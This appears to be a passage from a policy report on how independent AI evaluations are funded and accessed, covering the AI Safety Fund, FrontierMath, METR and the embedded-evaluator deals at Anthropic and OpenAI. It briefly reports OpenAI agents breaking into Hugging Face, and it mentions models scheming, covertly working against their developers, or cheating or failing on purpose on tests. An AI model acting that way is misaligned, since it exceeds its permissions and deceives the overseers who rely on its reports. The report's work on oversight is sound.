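Not all VCT scores are comparable, even though the benchmark is widely used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists 279 questions in the full benchmark, 43 fewer than in 2025. The developer left out 172 of them because they require images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the remaining 107.

Beam's result can't be compared with o3's 43.8% because the two models answered different sets of questions. A score on the smaller set is also less precise. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way on 322 independent questions, but about 9.5 on 107. The developer warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete benchmark.

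Refusals cause a similar problem. SecureBio reported that a model it tested before release set a new record on the VCT. On two related biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than the new model on the ones they answered. The ranking on those tests therefore depends on how the evaluator counts refusals.

SecureBio has dealt with part of this by testing many models itself. Its public dashboard collects all of its evaluation scores, which it says cover nine model companies and more than three years. Scores from one evaluator are better for comparing models than a collection of model cards. But if every comparison has to come from SecureBio, the fund has paid for a good evaluator more than for a test that anyone can apply.

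It is also unclear how well VCT scores predict danger. The test excludes openly hazardous material and, like DualChem, tests knowledge but not practical skill. SecureBio calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. In 2025 the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, paid for a separate laboratory study relevant to that question. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some of them with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. An advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide when to release them.

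### What slowed the bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights built a framework for evaluating how much AI models could help someone develop a bacterial weapon. It divides the development process into stages and has about 1,000 prompts. The Forum described the framework as complete in June 2025, but the dataset and the papers still had to pass a review for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. The Forum still described them as forthcoming in its annual report six months later.

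Some of the papers came out that December. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure of tasks and queries behind the prompts. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) covers putting the dataset into use.

One benchmark is probably easier to share than the other because of what each contains. SecureBio left out the most dangerous material, so it could share its questions with many users fairly soon. Nemesys followed the steps to making a weapon more closely, which may make its test more relevant to the real threat but also makes it harder to distribute. The fund's plan assumes that researchers can publish what they build, which is least likely to hold for tests of the capabilities that worry people most.

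### The calls for the second round

The AI Safety Fund invited open applications for its second round. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, both requests for proposals, opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. They offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, and the fund initially aimed to support eight to ten projects across the two fields. Universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies could apply. A third call, the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, closed on 31 January and capped budgets at $500,000.

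The cybersecurity call came closest to the aim of measuring capabilities. In it, the fund asked for benchmarks of a model's ability to find and exploit new vulnerabilities, and for uplift studies with proper comparison groups. In biosecurity, the fund wanted to know, for example, whether models could help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen, but it also invited work on removing hazardous knowledge from models. The call on agents was mostly about managing them, including how to verify an agent's identity, detect tampering or authenticate AI-generated media.

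The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated 11 December 2025, lists 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. The grants total more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. The table categorises the projects based only on their titles, so some may belong in another row.

| Type of project | Grantee and subject |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | FutureHouse: benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
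| | SecureBio: whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign: cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers |
| Capability evaluation and uplift study | Nemesys Insights: "ICS" benchmark and human uplift study |
| Uplift study | Morgan State University: cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools |
| Safeguard test | Faculty AI: automated red teaming for biosecurity |
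| | FAR.AI: the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| Something else | Apollo Research: monitors that detect scheming by agents |
| | California Institute of Technology: detection of protein-based biological threats |
| | Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of networks of agents |
| | University of Toronto: how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

"ICS" probably stands for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants and factories. If so, four of the 11 projects build a capability evaluation and a fifth measures uplift. If all the grants were about the same size, the four received roughly $1.9 million, a little over a third of the round. The rest may be good safety research, but most of it won't provide a new way to compare what models can do. The fund supported this mix because it had called for safeguards and oversight tools as well as tests.

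The second round is too recent to judge by its results. The Forum made the awards in November 2025, so a project that used its full year would finish around November 2026. SecureBio already has a benchmark for biology agents, called ABC-Bench. Its subject matches that of SecureBio's second grant, but the match doesn't show that the fund paid for it.

### Deployed models only

In April 2024 the fund limited its grants to research on models that developers had already released. The same rule applied to its cybersecurity and agent calls for proposals later that year. The biosecurity call also covered applications and specialised tools for designing biological molecules.

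The rule makes grants simpler to run because researchers can study a released model without negotiating for confidential access. Other people can also repeat the work. But the findings arrive after the public has the model, so they can't influence the decision to release it.

The rule restricts the research more than it restricts use of the resulting tests. SecureBio was able to run the VCT on an unreleased model because the developer gave it access, so a benchmark built on last year's models can still help with next year's release decisions. The rule limits uplift studies more, because their results apply to the model that participants used, and someone has to pay for another trial when a much better model appears.

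### Eleven months to choose the grantees

Nearly 11 months passed between the deadline of 20 January 2025 and the announcement in December. The change of administrator probably caused some of the delay, but it can't have caused all of it, because Meridian announced its closure about five months after the deadline.

If the work takes a year after the awards, an evaluation proposed in January 2025 might be ready 22 months later. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in about 14 months. A benchmark aimed at the weaknesses of early 2025 models could therefore be too easy before anyone uses it, although researchers can adapt their plans while they wait, and a test of dangerous skills may last longer than one of mathematics.

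The first round went faster. Awards began in April 2024, and SecureBio finished the VCT in the first half of 2025. Inviting selected researchers saves the fund from advertising a call and reviewing a hundred proposals, but it also favours people the fund already knows. The open call drew many more applicants, but two first-round grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys, won again. Because the field moves so quickly, a rolling call with decisions in a few weeks would probably work better than either method.

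### No common format

The second-round calls did little to make the resulting evaluations comparable. Reviewers scored each proposal on criteria such as feasibility, technical qualifications and plans for peer review, and preferred open-source licences unless openness would cause harm. The fund didn't ask applicants to use a shared harness, follow a common scoring rule or report their results in the same way. Individual grant agreements may include further requirements.

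The Frontier Model Forum has published material that could serve as a starting point, including early best practices for safety evaluations, a brief on how much detail of biological tests to disclose, and a taxonomy that sorts biological evaluations by method and subject. These documents give evaluators a shared vocabulary, but the Forum's *Publications* list has no template for the fund's grantees.

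The fund could have required every benchmark to have version numbers, a reference harness and a rule for counting refusals, which would have been very little work for grantees. The different versions of the VCT show why these details matter, and a fund that wants standardised evaluations should pay for them instead of hoping that users will agree on them later. A rigid format would be a mistake for such varied projects, though, because an uplift study with human participants can't use the same harness as a set of virology questions.

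### An industry body in charge

In its 2024 calls for proposals, the fund promised that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them wouldn't rule out a proposal. Meridian ran the fund at the time. The Forum now runs it, and the Forum's board consists of senior staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These include the four companies that helped pay for the fund.

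The Forum has a serious argument for this arrangement. In its notice of the transfer, the AI Safety Fund said that the Forum was closely connected to leading developers and could match research spending to emerging safety priorities. A grant-maker that talks to developers regularly may know which risks they can't yet measure, and the spread of the VCT suggests it can also get a finished test to them. An independent foundation might find that harder.

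But the people who set those priorities work for the companies whose models the grantees test. They could shape what outsiders learn without interfering with anyone's results, by leaving an awkward subject out of the next call for proposals so that researchers never build an evaluation for it. Company experts also had some influence under Meridian, through the advisory committee, but an outside administrator could overrule them or at least object.

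The second round is a weak test of this concern because, although the Forum announced the awards, applicants had responded to calls that Meridian issued. The list includes projects to find failures in models and their safeguards, which counts in the Forum's favour. The Forum's own choices will be clearer from how it spends the remaining money.

The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, before administrative costs. The remainder may be less, because the Forum's executive director writes in the annual report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. At the second round's average grant size, $2.8 million would pay for five or six more grants. For comparison, Good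 Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists one award of $3.39 million, made in June 2025 for an offensive cybersecurity benchmark at the University of California, Berkeley.

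## Choosing who pays for independent evaluation

Most of the AI Safety Fund's money is already committed, so future evaluations will depend largely on other sources. Developers hire evaluators directly, donors and governments support them, and investors have started to buy shares in them. These arrangements can differ in who picks the evaluator, who can end the funding, who owns the test items, and how long the money lasts. The terms described below are typical, but a contract can change any of them.

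| Source of money | Who picks the evaluator | Who can end the money | Who owns the test items | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested developer | The developer | The developer | Often the developer | One contract |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's administrator | The contributing companies | The evaluator or the fund | As long as companies contribute |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor | Usually the evaluator | One grant, often a few years |
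| Government | An agency | Ministers or the legislature | The agency, if it tests in-house | Until budgets or priorities change |
| Commercial investment | Customers | Investors, then customers | The evaluation company | Until the capital runs out, unless sales replace it |

### Money from the tested developer

A developer can pay immediately and has far more money than any evaluator. It also seems fair that the company that creates a risk should pay to measure it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for this directly because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

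The danger is that the evaluator will want another contract. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on AI audits, that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator in that position can choose a safer topic, soften a conclusion or stop elicitation early, all without falsifying anything.

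NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. An unfavourable report could therefore put that work at risk, as well as the evaluation fee.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

Direct funding can damage trust in a benchmark even if nobody manipulates a score. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025. When Epoch first published the benchmark in November 2024, its paper didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems.

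Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath hadn't known about OpenAI's role. After criticism on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that an agreement had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

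OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, and it later withheld part of Tier 4 from OpenAI entirely.

A held-out set of 50 is useful, but it can miss a lot. Suppose that a model scores about 25% and an evaluator compares its results on 250 problems whose solutions the developer has seen with those on the 50 others. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

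1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 13 points

Contamination that added ten points to the score on the 250 problems could easily go unnoticed.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But most readers who saw the 25% score in December 2024 did not know that OpenAI, which reported it, also owned the questions. Other developers did not have the same access, so the comparison between models was unequal even if OpenAI kept its promise.

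Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger engagements. The list includes two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data and a program to verify answers to the Open Problems set. Epoch AI commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes.

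The case suggests some rules for anyone who accepts a developer's money to build a test. The evaluator, or another body that isn't being tested, should own the test items. The developer should see no more of them than its competitors do, and only the evaluator should have the questions and answers used for the headline score. Contributors should know who is paying before they write anything, and the public should know before the first score is published. A written ban on training on the items is also worth having, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company obeys it.

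### Donations

Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse developers' money, as METR does. METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, which raised about $38 million for work by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. A notice of 14 August 2026 in METR's *Updates* announces commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Commitments may cover several years, so this figure can't be compared directly with one year's income.

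METR accepted no payment from OpenAI when it investigated how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. It follows the same rule for all its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Why donate?* states that it also can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Under an earlier, looser policy, which its founder Beth Barnes described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

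Other nonprofits set different limits on whose money they accept. AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent AI audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune that these donors know where the problems are and want more accountability (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). He may be right about their motives, but many such employees also own shares in their companies, so METR's stricter rule is safer for an organisation that publishes findings about individual developers.

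Even METR relies on AI companies for a significant amount of free computing on their models and for permission to test unreleased ones. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Donors can also stop giving. Epoch AI has received about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The amounts on Epoch's list of donations above $70,000 total about $50.1 million, so roughly 96% of that money came from one donor. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving has influenced Epoch's results, but if it lost interest, the other donors on the list couldn't come close to replacing its funding.

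METR names many supporters but doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends heavily on one of them. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation support both METR and the AI Safety Fund, and Jaan Tallinn has given to both the Fund and Epoch. This overlap means a few people's views about AI risk can affect which tests exist across much of the field.

More donations won't immediately produce more evaluations. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

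### Government grants and institutes

Governments can pay outside evaluators or do the testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

A government institute has no product to sell and doesn't depend on developers' fees. It can also work with classified information and keep dangerous test items secret. NIST's AITE programme shows how a government agency can run evaluations for less sensitive tasks. NIST keeps the data and publishes every participant's score.

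The United States tried a cheaper arrangement in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of NIST's current centre for testing advanced AI, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which would run them for developers. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI argues that this saves governments from building their own costly testing systems. But developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so officials might see mainly good scores. AITE's publication rule protects better against that.

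Public money doesn't give an institute authority over developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model, and that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute. Public funding can also disappear after an election or a change of policy, so an institute that tests models every year needs a budget that doesn't depend on one minister's support.

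### Investors and customers

Investors can supply more money than most donors. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance, raised $40 million in August 2026. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor. Vals has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion, also with money from Andreessen Horowitz (LMArena, 2026). That round was more than twice METR's recent commitments and over 12 times the whole AI Safety Fund.

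In the best case, a commercial evaluator earns enough to keep its tests sound for longer than a grant would last. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the investor's own announcement, points out that public benchmarks saturate and leak into training data. A company with regular income can write new private questions and retest models. Firms buying AI services will also pay for accurate results, because they lose money if they choose the wrong model.

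However, the models' developers are customers too. Inc. Russia reports that developers pay Vals to test their models, and that Vals co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to take the SAT, the US college entrance exam. But there are few frontier developers, so losing one as a customer could hurt an evaluation company badly, whereas the SAT has too many customers for any single student to threaten its income.

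Developers also use Vals's results to find and fix weaknesses in their models, so the company helps improve the products it judges. LMArena has a similar conflict because it sells evaluation services to AI developers whose models it publicly ranks. The dispute over private variants showed that its rules can affect which developers look best.

Commercial demand will also favour some subjects over others. Vals covers biosecurity and cybersecurity, but most businesses would rather know whether a model can review a contract than whether it can help make a pathogen. Investors may eventually sell the company, and its secret test items would go to the buyer. The worst buyer would be a developer, and an evaluator that takes investors' money could prevent that by putting the items in a trust that no developer can buy.

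### What the record of paid auditors shows

People who want to change how evaluators are paid often cite financial scandals. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's two roles at Anthropic raise the same concern, though nobody has accused Accenture of hiding anything.

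Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, prefers the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into investments and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency refused to give the highest rating, the bank could go to another. The penalties for bad work came too late and were too small to outweigh the lost business. The US government had certified these agencies, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI evaluators would prevent the same behaviour.

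These cases show how payment by the client can go wrong, but not how often it does, because most audits never become famous. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers left this system in place for one group of factories. For another, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of the measurements repeated. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

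Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and factories reduced their pollution. The experiment is strong evidence against letting clients choose and pay their auditors. It doesn't show that a central pool would be enough by itself, because the researchers changed several things at once.

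Repeated measurement also matters for AI. Standardised evaluations let a second evaluator check the first one's results, which is hard to do after a one-off investigation with private methods.

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to invent the measure. This difference affects the choice of funding because a wrong result may come from an honest mistake in a new test, which better incentives won't fix.

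A company nearly always wants its auditor to approve its accounts, but the result an AI developer wants depends on what is being tested. A developer benefits from a high score in mathematics, but a high score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons may force it to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release. An evaluator could please the developer on the weapons test by putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a lack of time.

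The greatest difference between financial auditing and AI evaluation is access. Listed companies have to open their accounts to an auditor, but a frontier developer can usually decide whether an evaluator sees an unreleased model at all. Changing who pays therefore removes only part of the pressure on evaluators, because even if METR refuses every payment, it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

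### A levy on AI spending

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common "AI Assessment Fund", which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest the Frontier Model Forum could start it by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to qualify, move on from a company after a set period, and have a protected way to report interference.

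Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They consider this similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The sums have grown since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The same rate would raise about $363 million in a year, an average of $91 million per company. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but if only half of it counted, the levy would still raise about $181 million, 15 times the total size of the AI Safety Fund.

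The proposal's main strength is that a company could no longer use fees to reward or punish an evaluator. It would also cost only five cents for every $100 of investment.

However, capital spending is a poor basis for dividing the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies that build data centres. If capital spending were defined strictly, the data centre's owner would pay most of the levy and the model's developer much less. A charge on the computing power used to train and run frontier models would be fairer, though companies would have to disclose more about that use.

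Contributions to the fund would be voluntary unless a law required them. A company that disliked a report could leave, and its competitors might follow if they didn't want to pay its share. Multi-year commitments would make leaving harder. If companies paid before the fund assigned an evaluator, they couldn't withhold money over a particular finding.

Evaluators would also probably struggle to spend $363 million well. NPR cites an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR already has trouble hiring. The fund would have to start smaller and spend part of its money on training people.

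Rotating evaluators creates a problem for standardised testing, because a change in the score could come from the new evaluator's methods rather than from the model. The fund should therefore own the test items and keep the test conditions constant, and rotate only the people who run the tests. Each new evaluator should also test some models in parallel with the previous evaluator to check that they get the same results.

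### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (28 September 2026) proposes a stronger public role through a US federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditors and accredit those who met them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job. The fees would also go towards helping new auditing firms enter the market.

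Assigning auditors centrally answers Scholl's objection better than accrediting them does. If banks had been unable to choose their rating agency, they couldn't have taken their business to a more lenient one. The Gujarat experiment also supports taking that choice away from the client. A central body could also compare results across many audits and notice an auditor whose scores were always unusually low or high.

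The opt-in design weakens the plan because the developer with the most to hide has the best reason to stay out, unless customers or insurers insist on an audit or the government offers something in return. Compulsory audits have drawbacks too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. He added that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

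Minimum standards could also become outdated quickly. If an auditor keeps its accreditation by running an approved list of benchmarks, it has little reason to replace one that has saturated. The clearinghouse would need to review the list often and reward auditors who find faults in it.

A government that wanted to protect a favoured developer could also interfere with the clearinghouse's decisions about who may audit and which auditor gets which company. The memo recommends that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, but this would not remove the risk of interference. Publishing the assignment rules, and choosing at random among qualified auditors without a conflict of interest, would make interference easier to spot.

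For some subjects, a random draw would have few auditors to choose from. Few organisations can test AI models on virology or advanced hacking, and some of their staff have worked at the companies concerned. The clearinghouse might have to accept an imperfect auditor and ask another to repeat part of the work.

The industry fund could start sooner because it doesn't need Congress. It is worth trying first if the companies accept an administrator they can't dismiss and give up their say over who tests them. If they keep either power, they will have pooled the money without giving up much control, and the case for a public clearinghouse becomes stronger.

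### New tests and repeated testing need different money

Both proposals are mainly about paying people to assess models. Research on new tests is a different kind of expense because nobody knows in advance whether a new way of measuring deception or laboratory skill will work, and finding out may take a year. Developers have little reason to pay for a test that might embarrass them, and their competitors would benefit from it for free. Grants from donors or governments suit this work because these funders can support an uncertain idea without expecting sales.

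The cost of running an existing test is more predictable, but it recurs with every new model. FrontierMath Erdős costs up to $20,400 per model, so running it on 30 new models in a year would cost up to $612,000. That is more than the AI Safety Fund's average second-round grant, and it excludes staff pay and repairs to faulty items. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which would cover about 29 runs at that price. A donor can cover these costs for a while, but the money could otherwise have gone to research.

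Fees are a better source of money for repeated testing. A pooled fund could pay them, or each developer could pay for its own runs of a test that someone else has funded and owns. The risk of developers influencing the evaluator is much smaller when it charges them all the same price, tests their models under the same conditions and publishes every score. The fee should also include a share of the cost of replacing old test items, because an owner who earns money only when someone runs the test has a reason to keep selling it after saturation.

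## Securing access to models and the right to publish

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. The developer decides whether outsiders may test an unreleased model, for how long, and which documents and staff they may consult. It often also has a say in what they publish.

The investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows how this dependence puts pressure on evaluators that funding can't remove. METR took no payment for the investigation. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their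 report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### What each level of access can answer

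| Level of access | Capability questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can customers do with the product, and how does it compare with its competitors? | Whether refusals hide an ability |
| Unreleased model | Does the model reach a danger threshold before the public gets it? | Whether the released version will perform the same way |
| Model without safeguards | How much could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | Whether the developer trained it on the test or left out other results |
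| Internal records and staff | Did the developer test the model hard enough? How much does AI speed up the developer's own research? | How the model compares with those of less open companies |

Anyone can repeat a test that uses only the public interface, but the model's refusals can make the result almost meaningless. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 biology questions and answers 39 of the other 65 correctly. Without safeguards, it might have got anywhere from none to all of the refused questions right, so its score would be between 39% and 74%. If it refuses 90 questions and gets 6 of the other 10 right, the range is 6% to 96%. Some models refused this often on SecureBio's biology tests.

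When evaluators test a model before release, their results can influence the release. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. METR published pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Early access is of little use without enough time for elicitation. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Further analysis changed the findings of a 2025 security test of ChatGPT Agent by NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, then called CAISI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two vulnerabilities and at first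 thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but its team later combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute models with some safeguards lifted, along with access to their written reasoning, or chains of thought (TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*). The institute used this access to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. Tests of a model's maximum capability need the same kind of access. Written reasoning also helps evaluators notice when a model is cheating or failing on purpose.

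Some questions about capabilities can't be settled with a benchmark. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk from AI that automates AI research, relying partly on a survey of how its models were being used. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. An outsider who saw only the models' test scores couldn't have made these criticisms.

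Developers have reason to limit access for security as well as to avoid criticism. An evaluator that works with several companies holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) describes how it protects this information, for example with automatic checks on new logins and security audits at least once a year. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small team that asks for access to unreleased models should expect questions about its security, and its grant should cover the security measures it needs to answer them well.

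### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two anonymous sources familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

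Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

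METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

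One weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR can protest the decision but can't overrule it. The right to protest still has some value because an unjustified redaction would draw a public complaint from an evaluator Anthropic chose.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

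SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test with money from the AI Safety Fund, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic allowed it to publish a pilot review of the previous report and will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

If evaluators need a company's permission to publish, even their favourable reports are less credible, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. The absence of a report is just as hard to interpret. Announcing a review before it starts helps a little, because people will notice if no report follows. Anthropic has done that for SecureBio's current review, but it could still approve only a softened version of the report.

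The top tier has limits too. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This separation protects trade secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare Anthropic with its competitors.

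Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. He offers no data, but the workload is a real problem. Random samples can help the team detect common failures. If it reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misconduct, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. But a million transcripts could still contain almost 10,000 cases. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare but serious events, and it works only if the evaluators draw the samples themselves.

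### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it described in the post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the subjects as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
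| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help monitor and debug them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after their main training |

Most of this work concerns propensity and safeguards, so it won't produce new capability scores that people can compare across companies. The four assessors also differ in how independent they are in practice. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

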